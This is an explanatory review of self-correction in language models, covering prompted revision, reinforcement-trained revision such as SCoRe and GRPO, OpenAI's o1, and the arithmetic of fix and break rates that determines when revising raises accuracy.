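# Revising answers at run time and training models to self-correct: how OpenAI's o1 approach relates to both

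## Revising, training to revise, and what o1 does

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model finds and repairs mistakes in its own answers. A user can ask a finished model to check its answer and try again, or a developer can train the model to revise well. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out long working before each answer and sometimes goes back to redo a step. Such models are now called reasoning models. o1 resembles both approaches because OpenAI trained it to work this way, but the revising happens while it answers each question, after training is over. Researchers still disagree about how much o1 and the two approaches have in common.

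### Tokens, weights and traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question and its own output, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an attempt by outsiders to work out how one might build o1, describes this in the notation of reinforcement learning. The text so far is a state *s*, the next token is an action *a*, and the model is a policy π(*a*|*s*), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The model's output becomes part of its input, which matters a great deal for self-correction. A wrong number written early on changes the probabilities of everything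 after it, and so does a phrase like "let me check that".

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network, which training changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text to get a base model, which is good at continuing text. In post-training, they refine it, either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses, or by reinforcement learning, where it produces its own responses and a reward makes the good ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit a form of reinforcement learning called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check whether an answer is right. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an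 outcome reward.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but a developer can still get better answers by using more computation on each question, usually by letting the model write more text. This is called test-time compute. The text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison doubted that "reasoning" has a robust definition for language models, but the trace is text, so anyone with access to it can read it, count things in it and edit it.

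The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle to show the difference a trace can make. Something is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then forced each line of the riddle to fit. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean. The second system never took back an answer, so it didn't correct a mistake but wrote more before committing to an answer. A higher score alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

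### Three procedures with one name

Huang, Chen and colleagues noted in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that the definition of self-correction varied from paper to paper, above all in whether the feedback came from the model itself or from a person, another model or a tool. Even without outside feedback, the term covers at least three procedures.

One short problem can illustrate them. If *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, what remainder does (*n*+2)(*n*+4)(*n*+6) leave? The three factors have the same remainders as 4, 6 and 8, whose product is 192. Since 7 × 27 is 189, the answer is 3. Suppose a model reaches 192 but then writes that the remainder is 1.

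Prompted revision adds an instruction without changing the model's weights, so any skill the model shows in reviewing was already there. Huang and colleagues used three steps: the model answers, reviews its answer, then answers the question again after seeing its review. One of their review prompts told the model to allow that the answer might be right or wrong, then said, "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." On the remainder problem, the model might redo the division during its review and find 3, or it might approve its first answer of 1. If it had first answered 3, the review might lead it to abandon that correct answer. Two rates therefore describe any such procedure: the fix rate, which is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the break rate, which is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong.

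Trained self-correction keeps the two attempts but changes the model's weights beforehand. The remainder problem comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), whose method, SCoRe, rewards a model for improving on its first attempt. In the paper's transcript, the trained model first answers 1. It then receives a fixed instruction, beginning "There might be an error in the solution above", and writes a second solution. There it replaces the 8 by its remainder, 1, before multiplying, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and answers 3. The checker that supplied the reward during training is no longer present, so the model must detect any error without outside feedback. A user could not tell this transcript from a lucky case of prompted revision, because the effect of the training would show up only over many problems, as a higher fix rate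 or a lower break rate.

A reasoning model trained by outcome reward writes a single response, with any revision inside it, and is never asked for a second attempt. On the same problem, the trace might read "4 × 6 × 8 is 192, which leaves 1; wait, 7 × 27 is 189, so it leaves 3." During training, the model would produce many responses to this problem, and the checker would compare only the last line of each with the correct answer. A response that went straight to 3 would earn the same reward as one that made the mistake and corrected it. Training therefore reinforces rechecking only if traces that contain it end in correct answers more often, or if it happens to occur alongside something else that does. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on outcome rewards and published its method, whereas o1's method has to be inferred.

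### What OpenAI said about o1, and what it withheld

The discussion started with one sentence in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, which says that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning. According to the announcement, o1 also learns to break hard steps into easier ones and to change approach when the current one fails. The system card, a safety document of the same date, is about as brief. It credits training with teaching the models to improve how they think, try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes" (OpenAI, 2024).

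The evidence in OpenAI's announcement was a pair of charts showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, with one response per problem. Accuracy rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning in the first chart and with the time the model spends on its trace in the second. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of a few points requires multiplying the computation again. OpenAI left the absolute figures off those axes.

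The charts' slopes can still be read. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, worked out that each chart spans roughly a hundredfold increase in computation. A hundred times more training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more computation at test time raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the training rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the computation. A later OpenAI chart, which follows o1 and its successor o3 through training, is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

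These curves are good evidence that both kinds of computation help, but weak evidence of self-correction, because neither axis measures corrections. A model that had learned to work more carefully the first time, without revising anything, could produce the same curves. The charts also separate training from run time less cleanly than they seem to. Every point on the thinking-time curve comes from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and every point on the training curve comes from a model that writes a trace before it answers. OpenAI did not report whether the traces grew longer as training went on. If they did, part of the improvement along the training curve is due to additional test-time compute.

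OpenAI gave too little detail to settle some of this. It said the training used a large-scale, data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but did not disclose the reward, the training problems or the update rule. It also hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the traces usable for monitoring the model, which it believed required not training policy compliance or user preferences into them. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

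OpenAI did publish a handful of sample traces in the announcement. Zeng and colleagues sorted the behaviour in them into six types, including self-evaluation ("Let's check this with the second pair") and self-correction ("Wait, the correct formula is", in a chemistry problem). So o1 did sometimes revise mid-trace, but because OpenAI chose these few samples, they cannot show how often o1 revises or how often revising fixes a wrong answer.

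OpenAI still hides the raw traces of its reasoning models, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide from the period of GPT-5.5. The traces can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and developers can turn the effort up or down. The exceptions are the two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and which give their full traces. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), their post-training resembled that of o4-mini, one of o1's successors, with a stage of supervised fine-tuning followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI added that it had put no direct supervision on the traces, in line with its principles since o1-preview. This is consistent with rewarding outcomes, but it does not establish what o1's reward was. Most of what outsiders know about this kind of training comes from open models and can be applied to o1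 only by analogy, though the analogy is probably good.

### From "runtime or learned" to questions with answers

Papers in this area tend to distinguish revision at run time from revision learned in training. *ScRPO* (2025), a typical example, describes most earlier reflection techniques as working at inference time and contrasts them with its own training method, in which the model learns from the reward when and how to correct itself. This distinction fairly describes where the engineering effort goes, but the mechanisms are not fully separate, because a model can learn to revise during training and then revise at run time, as the one in Kumar and colleagues' transcript did.

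The effects of training and of longer reasoning at run time are hard to separate. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed to be its base. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points remained when the two models' outputs were equally long, and the other 28 came with traces up to 30 times as long. On a mock AIME, 4 points remained at equal length and 45 came with longer traces. Two researchers at Epoch AI had used much the same data and attributed about half of the gain to training, because they counted any improvement the model showed with its thinking mode off as an effect of training. Ord's accounting seems better, since even in that mode the model wrote about twice as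 much as the base model. But his 28 points also depend on training, which by his own description taught the model to use such long traces productively.

It is more useful to ask narrower questions, and three of them are open to experiment.

A reasoning model's trace often reaches a candidate answer before the final one, then continues with reflection, in which the model re-examines what it has written. *First Try Matters* (2025) disputes what it calls a widespread belief that this reflection is what makes reasoning models accurate. If it is, reflection should often replace wrong candidates with right ones.

 

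Training may have created the ability to revise, or only the habit of using it. Kumar and colleagues assumed that models often have knowledge they fail to use. For example, a model may complete part of a proof when given the rest, yet fail to write the whole proof from scratch. Zeng and colleagues likewise held that prompts can bring out o1's six behaviours, as supervised fine-tuning can. If the ability was already there, a base model should solve many of the same problems as the trained model when it gets enough tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled responses solves.

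Inserting "wait" into the base model's working on the remainder problem, right after the wrong 1, would test whether the same text helps when the model didn't produce it itself. If the base model then finds the 3, much of the benefit comes from the text, and training mainly taught the model to produce it without prompting. If only the trained model recovers, its weights contribute something that the inserted text alone does not.

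If o1's gain comes from revision and its base model revises just as well when prompted, training largely taught o1 to revise without being prompted. If o1's reasoning traces rarely overturn a wrong answer, most of the improvement comes from a better first derivation, not self-correction. If o1 recovers from errors that its base model can't correct under any prompt, training has added a skill.

Theory can show when a second look raises accuracy and which habits an outcome reward encourages. Experiments that ask an unchanged model to check its answer measure what prompting alone achieves. Training experiments with two attempts measure what rewarding the second attempt adds. Counts of candidate answers in real traces show how often reasoning models turn a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers can also plant errors or pauses in a trace to test whether the text causes the recovery. Comparisons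 between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version give evidence on whether the ability was there before that training. Researchers also look inside networks for activity that accompanies revising and try to increase or decrease it. Developers' reports are the only source on models such as o1, whose weights and raw traces outsiders cannot examine.

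## Theory: when revising helps, and what an outcome reward teaches

Three numbers determine whether a second look raises accuracy. Let *p* be the share of problems a model gets right at its first attempt, *f* its fix rate and *b* its break rate. After revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, *p*(1 − *b*), plus those that were wrong and that the model fixed, (1 − *p*)*f*:

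accuracy after revision = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Revision gains (1 − *p*)*f* and loses *pb*, so it helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.10, a model that attempts 1,000 problems starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. When it revises, it fixes 40 of the wrong answers and breaks 80 of the right ones, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Its fix rate is twice its break rate, but at 80% accuracy the fix rate must be more than four times the break rate for revision to help. The same two rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 55%.

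The required ratio of fix rate to break rate rises steeply with starting accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, puts it at 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, even a model that fixed every error would lose accuracy if it broke more than one right answer in 19. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Zhang found that Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, because its ratio was 6.4 and it needed 8.4. It fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones.

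A model is at the break-even point if it ignores its first answer and solves the problem again from scratch. It is then exactly as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so its accuracy stays the same on average. To improve, it must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, or produce better answers when given its first attempt.

Readers often can't work out either rate from published accuracies. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising without feedback. Reitich worked out that GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or fixed all nine and broken 17. The rates also depend on the prompt and the set of problems, so a fix rate from one experiment is weak evidence of how often the same model will fix its errors elsewhere.

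The same threshold applies when a model revises repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) that if *f* and *b* stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*) from any starting point. With the rates above, that limit is about 0.67. A model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.76 and then 0.73, while one that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.55 and then 0.585. Over five rounds with eight models, measured accuracy followed the predicted curves closely. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though a plausible one in their set-up, where the model was given only its latest answer in each round. In a reasoning trace, the context includes everything the model has written so far, and Yang and colleagues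 acknowledge that their theory does not cover long traces.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

Better models therefore need better judgement if they are to gain from revising. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, make this precise by splitting both rates. To fix an error, a model has to flag the answer as doubtful and then find the right one, so *f* is a detection rate times a repair rate. To break a right answer, it has to raise a false alarm and then settle on something else, so *b* is a false-alarm rate times a damage rate. Revision pays only if

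detection rate / false-alarm rate > (*p* × damage rate) / ((1 − *p*) × repair rate)

Suppose a model repairs half of the errors it detects, and every false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues expect on open-ended questions. If the model detects 60% of its errors, revising improves accuracy only when false alarms affect fewer than 7.5% of its right answers at *p* = 0.80, or fewer than about 1.6% at *p* = 0.95.

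Perfect error detection would not guarantee a large gain in accuracy either. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered four-choice questions and were then told only whether each answer was right. Compared with unaided reflection, this feedback raised accuracy by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The models differed in how often they corrected answers they had been told were wrong.

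Unreadable answers can also inflate a measured fix rate. If a grading program can't find the answer in a model's first response, it marks the response wrong. A second response that gives the same answer more legibly then counts as a fix. In a small test of two very large models, Chen and colleagues saw gains of up to 27.5 points, but changes between two readable answers contributed no net gain.

### Judging an answer and producing one

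Without outside feedback, the model that wrote the wrong answer also has to detect it. Apart from whatever it gains by working longer, it can improve only if it judges answers better than it produces them, which researchers call a generation-verification gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model write many responses to each problem and score each one. They keep the high scorers and define the gap as the accuracy of the kept responses minus the accuracy of all the responses. If half the responses are right, and filtering keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the kept responses are right and the gap is about 17 points.

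Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about language models in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Finding the most probable whole response to a prompt can be intractable, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. For some problems, though, checking saves little work. To check whether 192 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, a model more or less has to do the division again.

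Song and colleagues measured the gap on school and contest mathematics. Several small models, including Llama-2 7B, solved some of the problems but showed no gap under nearly every scoring method. In larger models, the gap as a share of the room for improvement grew with pre-training computation under some scoring methods. When the judge stayed the same, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers improved. A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be so subtle that only a very strong judge would catch them.

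For facts, the gap between checking an answer and producing one resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained four families of open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to confirm it better when later trained on unrelated facts. The researchers also tested GPT 5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

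Those figures look promising for revision. With 88% detection, 20% false alarms and *p* = 0.5, revising would raise accuracy if the model repaired more than 23% of the errors it detected, even if every false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one. But a model that cannot recall the right score may have nothing better to replace the wrong one with. The experimenters also supplied the wrong scores, and the model would probably find its own wrong guesses more plausible.

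*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can train itself on its own judgements. The puzzles describe people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Google's Gemma 3 wrote solutions, judged them, and was then trained to favour those it had approved over those it had rejected. One round raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-weight version from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when true answers replaced the model's judgements. Two rounds, with easier puzzles first, raised it to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% using true answers.

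The version with 12 billion weights rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it trained on its own revisions, each paired with the solution it had rejected. That nearly matched the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The same procedure did not help the version with 1 billion weights, which stayed at 7.8%. So a model's own judgement can nearly replace an answer key on puzzles like these, but only if the model is already good enough. The benefit also runs out after a few rounds of self-training. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to roughly zero by then, presumably because the model had already learned to produce answers it rates highly, so its ratings could teach it little more.

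### Sharpening

Self-training of this kind adds no outside information, so it is not obvious why it should help. Huang, Block and colleagues propose that it works by sharpening, which means moving probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. A sharpened model answers each prompt *x* with approximately the response *y* that maximises a self-reward *r*(*y*|*x*), a score computed from the base model alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model.

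Suppose a base model gives three possible responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on this self-reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, has a known optimum in which each probability is raised to some power above one and then rescaled. Power sampling aims at such a distribution without training. Squaring gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Accuracy rises from 60% to 78% if the most probable response is right, but falls from 30% to 20% if the second most probable is right. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy only where the model tends to rate correct responses higher.

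Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 responses per problem and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat building a response from the most likely token at each step. They also proved that fine-tuning on top-rated responses requires coverage, meaning that the base model must already give good responses enough probability for them to turn up in sampling. Reinforcement learning can in principle escape this limit by deliberately exploring. Qi and colleagues' results on the logic puzzles fit the sharpening account. Self-training raised pass@1 while pass@32 barely moved, so the model mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

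An outcome reward differs from a self-reward because it comes from a checker that has the right answer. Each reward adds information the model may have lacked, so the argument that self-training cannot create information does not apply to R1 or, probably, to o1. Coverage still matters, since the checker can reward a right answer only when the model produces one.

### GRPO and four traces

DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is the clearest published example of learning from outcomes. With a checker that gives 1 or 0, one update goes as follows:

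1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each response a reward, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make every token of a response more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update pushes any token.
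5. The model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Imagine that a model writes four traces on the remainder problem, all of which reach 192 and then differ.

| Trace | What it says after "192 leaves" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | "3" | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, then fixed | "1; wait, 3" | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong throughout | "1" | 0 | −1 |
| Right, then spoiled | "3; wait, 1" | 0 | −1 |

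The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage. In the trace that fixes its error, the wrong "1" therefore gets the same +1 as the "wait" that leads to the correction. A theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this holds generally, because GRPO distinguishes good traces from bad ones but never good tokens from bad ones within a trace.

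Comparing traces recovers some of the information that each trace lacks. Right after "192 leaves", the tokens "3" and "1" each get +1 from one trace and −1 from another, so the rewards for the first answer cancel, but the rewards for what follows do not. After the wrong "1", continuing with "wait" earns +1 and stopping earns −1. After the right "3", stopping earns +1 and "wait" earns −1. This group would therefore train the model to recheck the wrong answer and keep the right one, even though the checker never evaluated the rechecking. On this one problem, the model could memorise which number to recheck. To do the same on new problems, it needs some general sign that an answer is wrong, so the result again depends on how well it can judge its own work.

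The cancellation is exact only if all tokens count equally. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) explains that the original GRPO averages over the tokens within each trace first, so each token in a longer trace counts for less. If the traces that recheck are twice as long as the others, "3" gains more from the short right trace than it loses from the long spoiled one, and the group also pushes the model towards answering correctly on the first try. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most libraries now average over all tokens instead.

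The mix of traces also affects what the model learns. Every right trace in a group gets the same advantage, so the more common route to a right answer gets more credit in total, as *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out. If the model usually gets a problem right at once and only occasionally by fixing an error, most of the credit goes to the direct route. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that advantages are larger when nearly all the responses in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. On a hard problem, one right trace among eight gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the seven wrong ones get about −0.4 each. If that one success came from catching an error, the update strongly favours catching it. If all eight traces fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

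Averaged over many traces, the outcome reward is accuracy. For a trace with one candidate answer and one bout of reflection, that is again *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p*, *b* and *f* are now the first-attempt accuracy, break rate and fix rate within the trace. At *p* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.10, lowering the break rate by one point adds 0.8 points to final accuracy, raising first-attempt accuracy by one point adds 0.7, and raising the fix rate by one point adds only 0.2. At *p* = 0.20, raising the fix rate by one point would add 0.8. How much training changes each rate also depends on how easily the model can change it, but once a model gets most problems right, it has more to gain from avoiding errors and leaving right answers alone than from fixing mistakes.

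An outcome reward thus punishes spoiling a right answer, but it gives no more credit for fixing an error than for avoiding it. It can even train a model not to revise, because traces without reflection earn more reward on average when the model's ratio of *f* to *b* is below break-even. This resembles the behaviour collapse seen in two-attempt training, where a model stops changing its first answer. Developers who want finer control can score parts of a trace separately. *Know When to Stop* (2026) does this by tracking the model's intermediate answers, on the grounds that even a correct trace wastes computation if it drifts away from the right answer before correcting itself.

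### A spectral theory of missed errors

Models often correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for it.

They represent the model's internal activity at step *t* as a vector *h*ₜ, and assume that each step adds a change to the previous vector. A matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small disturbance in one step's activity alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over a whole text of *T* steps gives an operator *F*, which carries an early disturbance through to the end. The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, disturbances die away when *F* acts repeatedly. The main theorem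 states that the blind spot occurs if and only if ρ is at least 1. It assumes that the updates are additive, the matrices are bounded, and the largest eigenvalue is not repeated. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of each training step, supports a separate theorem on reinforcement learning.

The proof uses standard linear algebra to describe how disturbances behave, but it asserts the link to noticing errors without deriving it. According to the proof, a model cannot detect a persistent error because the error leaves it at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one. This supposedly doesn't apply to a user's error, which enters as text, but a model's own output also re-enters as text. The additive update also describes a transformer, the standard design for language models, poorly, because a transformer's additions link successive layers at one token, not one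 token to the next. Even if a disturbance did die away, the model might only have lost track of the error, while the wrong number remained in the text.

According to another theorem, a marker such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if its relative effect on internal activity exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In the proof, Petrova and Vejsiu derive the opposite inequality and then reverse it. The threshold falls to zero once ρ reaches 1, so it rules out no marker in exactly the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. They concede that it is "vacuous" there. They test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, although they estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for the two text models with large blind spots.

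Most of the numerical agreement comes from fitting. The main theorem gives a yes or a no, so it can't predict a percentage, and the reported error of 3.2% comes from a straight line fitted to ρ and the measured blind-spot rates. The 64.5% average and the 89.3% reduction from adding "Wait" are earlier results that the theory recovers after the fact. The paper adds a correlation. Two text models labelled as trained by supervised fine-tuning had a radius above 1 and blind spots above 60%, while two labelled as trained by reinforcement learning had a radius of about 0.8 or less and blind spots below 10%. But DeepSeek made one of the second pair, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, by supervised fine-tuning on R1's output. The theory is a conjecture at best, and it provides little evidence about why models miss their own errors.

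### What the equations leave open

Suppose one model gets 80% of problems right at its first attempt, fixes 80% of its errors and breaks 10% of its right answers. Another gets 88% right and never revises. Both end at 88% and get the same reward. Theory does not establish which kind of model reinforcement learning tends to produce, or whether the base model could already have fixed those errors if asked. There is also no good theory yet of long traces, where a model may change its answer several times with access to all its earlier work. Answering these questions requires measuring *p*, *f* and *b* before and after training.

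## Asking an unchanged model to check its answer

In 2023, two methods popularised having a model revise its own answers. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it using the criticism, sometimes several times. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both groups reported gains on several kinds of task.

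Later that year, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They repeated experiments of this kind and traced the gains on reasoning tasks to help from outside the model.

### Answer keys and weak first prompts

On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, Reflexion compared each answer with the correct one and told the model whether they matched. RCI, another method from 2023, stopped revising as soon as the answer was right. Under that rule, a model can fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones, so revision cannot lower its accuracy. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise its answers up to twice, with and without this rule.

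| Test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the correct answer | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

Guessing could account for nearly all of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked an untried option at random each time the rule let it continue, it would have corrected half of its errors in two rounds and reached 87.9% accuracy. When it reviewed its answers without the answer key, its accuracy fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

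Two of their transcripts show that asking GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one. In one problem, a host is buying $2 gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests, and needs 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 applied the reduction twice and got $18. After the request, it applied the reduction once and got the correct $24. The other problem asks how much Terry spends over 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and they are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but in its review it wrote that it had made a mistake, and it ended with a wrong answer.

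That prompt implies that the answer contains problems, and more neutral wording lowered accuracy less. GPT-4-Turbo initially scored 91.5% on 200 GSM8K problems. One round of revision lowered its accuracy to 88.0% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", and to 91.0%, one fewer correct answer, when the prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain. None of the three prompts tested on this model improved its accuracy.

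Self-Refine had a different fault. In one of its tasks, the model writes a passage that includes 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that the passage had to include all of them, and only the feedback stage made this clear. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the share of included words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, the first attempt included 81.8% of them, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

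Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar faults across the literature up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model could give with the information available during revision. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for first answers contained worked examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts were sound. Studies of removing harmful content often did not ask for harmless text in the first prompt. Excluding such cases, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using its own feedback. Revision did work when the feedback came from a reliable source. In Reflexion's coding and game experiments, for example, a code interpreter or the game itself showed the model what had failed.

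Revision also takes extra computation, which a model could use in other ways. Huang and colleagues tested a debate method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. After two rounds, or nine responses in all, it scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response. Taking the most common answer among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The debate improved on a single response mostly because it drew on several attempts.

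### Counting what revision fixes and spoils

The early studies covered only a few models. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations. Not every model had results for every test, so the comparison covered 82 pairings of model and test. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

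Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. It fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones, a break rate of 19.1%. With the same fix and break rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 72%.

The starting score is also oddly low, since Llama-3.1-8B ordinarily solves most GSM8K problems. Much larger models also started very low in Zhang's runs, including Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9% and Gemma 3 27B at 21.2%. Zhang limited answers to 256 tokens in at least one GSM8K run. If a similar limit applied to Llama, many of its first attempts may not have had room for the working, and the model may have used its second attempt to finish the problem rather than to correct its answer.

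On Corr2Cause, answering "no" to every question scores 84.77%, and three models scored exactly that on their first attempt. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised, but it could have done so just by answering "no" more often. The revision prompt may have encouraged this, since its instructions were to correct any answer that the premise did not justify. Some of the losses look artificial too. Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. The drop probably reflects unreadable answers or wholesale switching of answers rather than bad reasoning.

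Zhang's experiment on prompt wording is cleaner because it holds the first answers fixed. Eleven models revised their BoolQ answers under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, and fell least under the neutral one. The harder an instruction pushed models to switch, the more the harmful changes it added outnumbered the helpful ones.

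A cautious enough instruction can stop revision altogether. With one GSM8K prompt to act as a verifier and keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction, OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after revision. Its break rate (right answers made wrong) and fix rate (wrong answers made right) were both zero, so the zero break rate is little evidence of good judgement.

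### Revising or answering again

A model's accuracy can change on a second attempt even if it makes no use of its first answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a team at Amazon controlled for this by having five models revise their answers and also answer the same questions again without seeing their first answers. The team ran each condition ten times. Crowdworkers also did the two-pass task, with the same prompts as the models.

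In one test, models chose which of four explanations best matched an answer to a maths question. Four of the five models scored about the same whether they revised or started afresh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised (80.9% against 82.9%). On questions about the order of events, revising made little difference, except that Claude gained 1.8 points over starting afresh. The team writes that no model gained significantly, but its statistical table marks this gain as significant. In the third test, models predicted the star rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. All five were further from the true ratings when they revised.

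People improved on all three tests. On average, they went from 83.0% to 88.0% at matching explanations and from 38.2% to 40.0% on the order of events, and their mean squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00.

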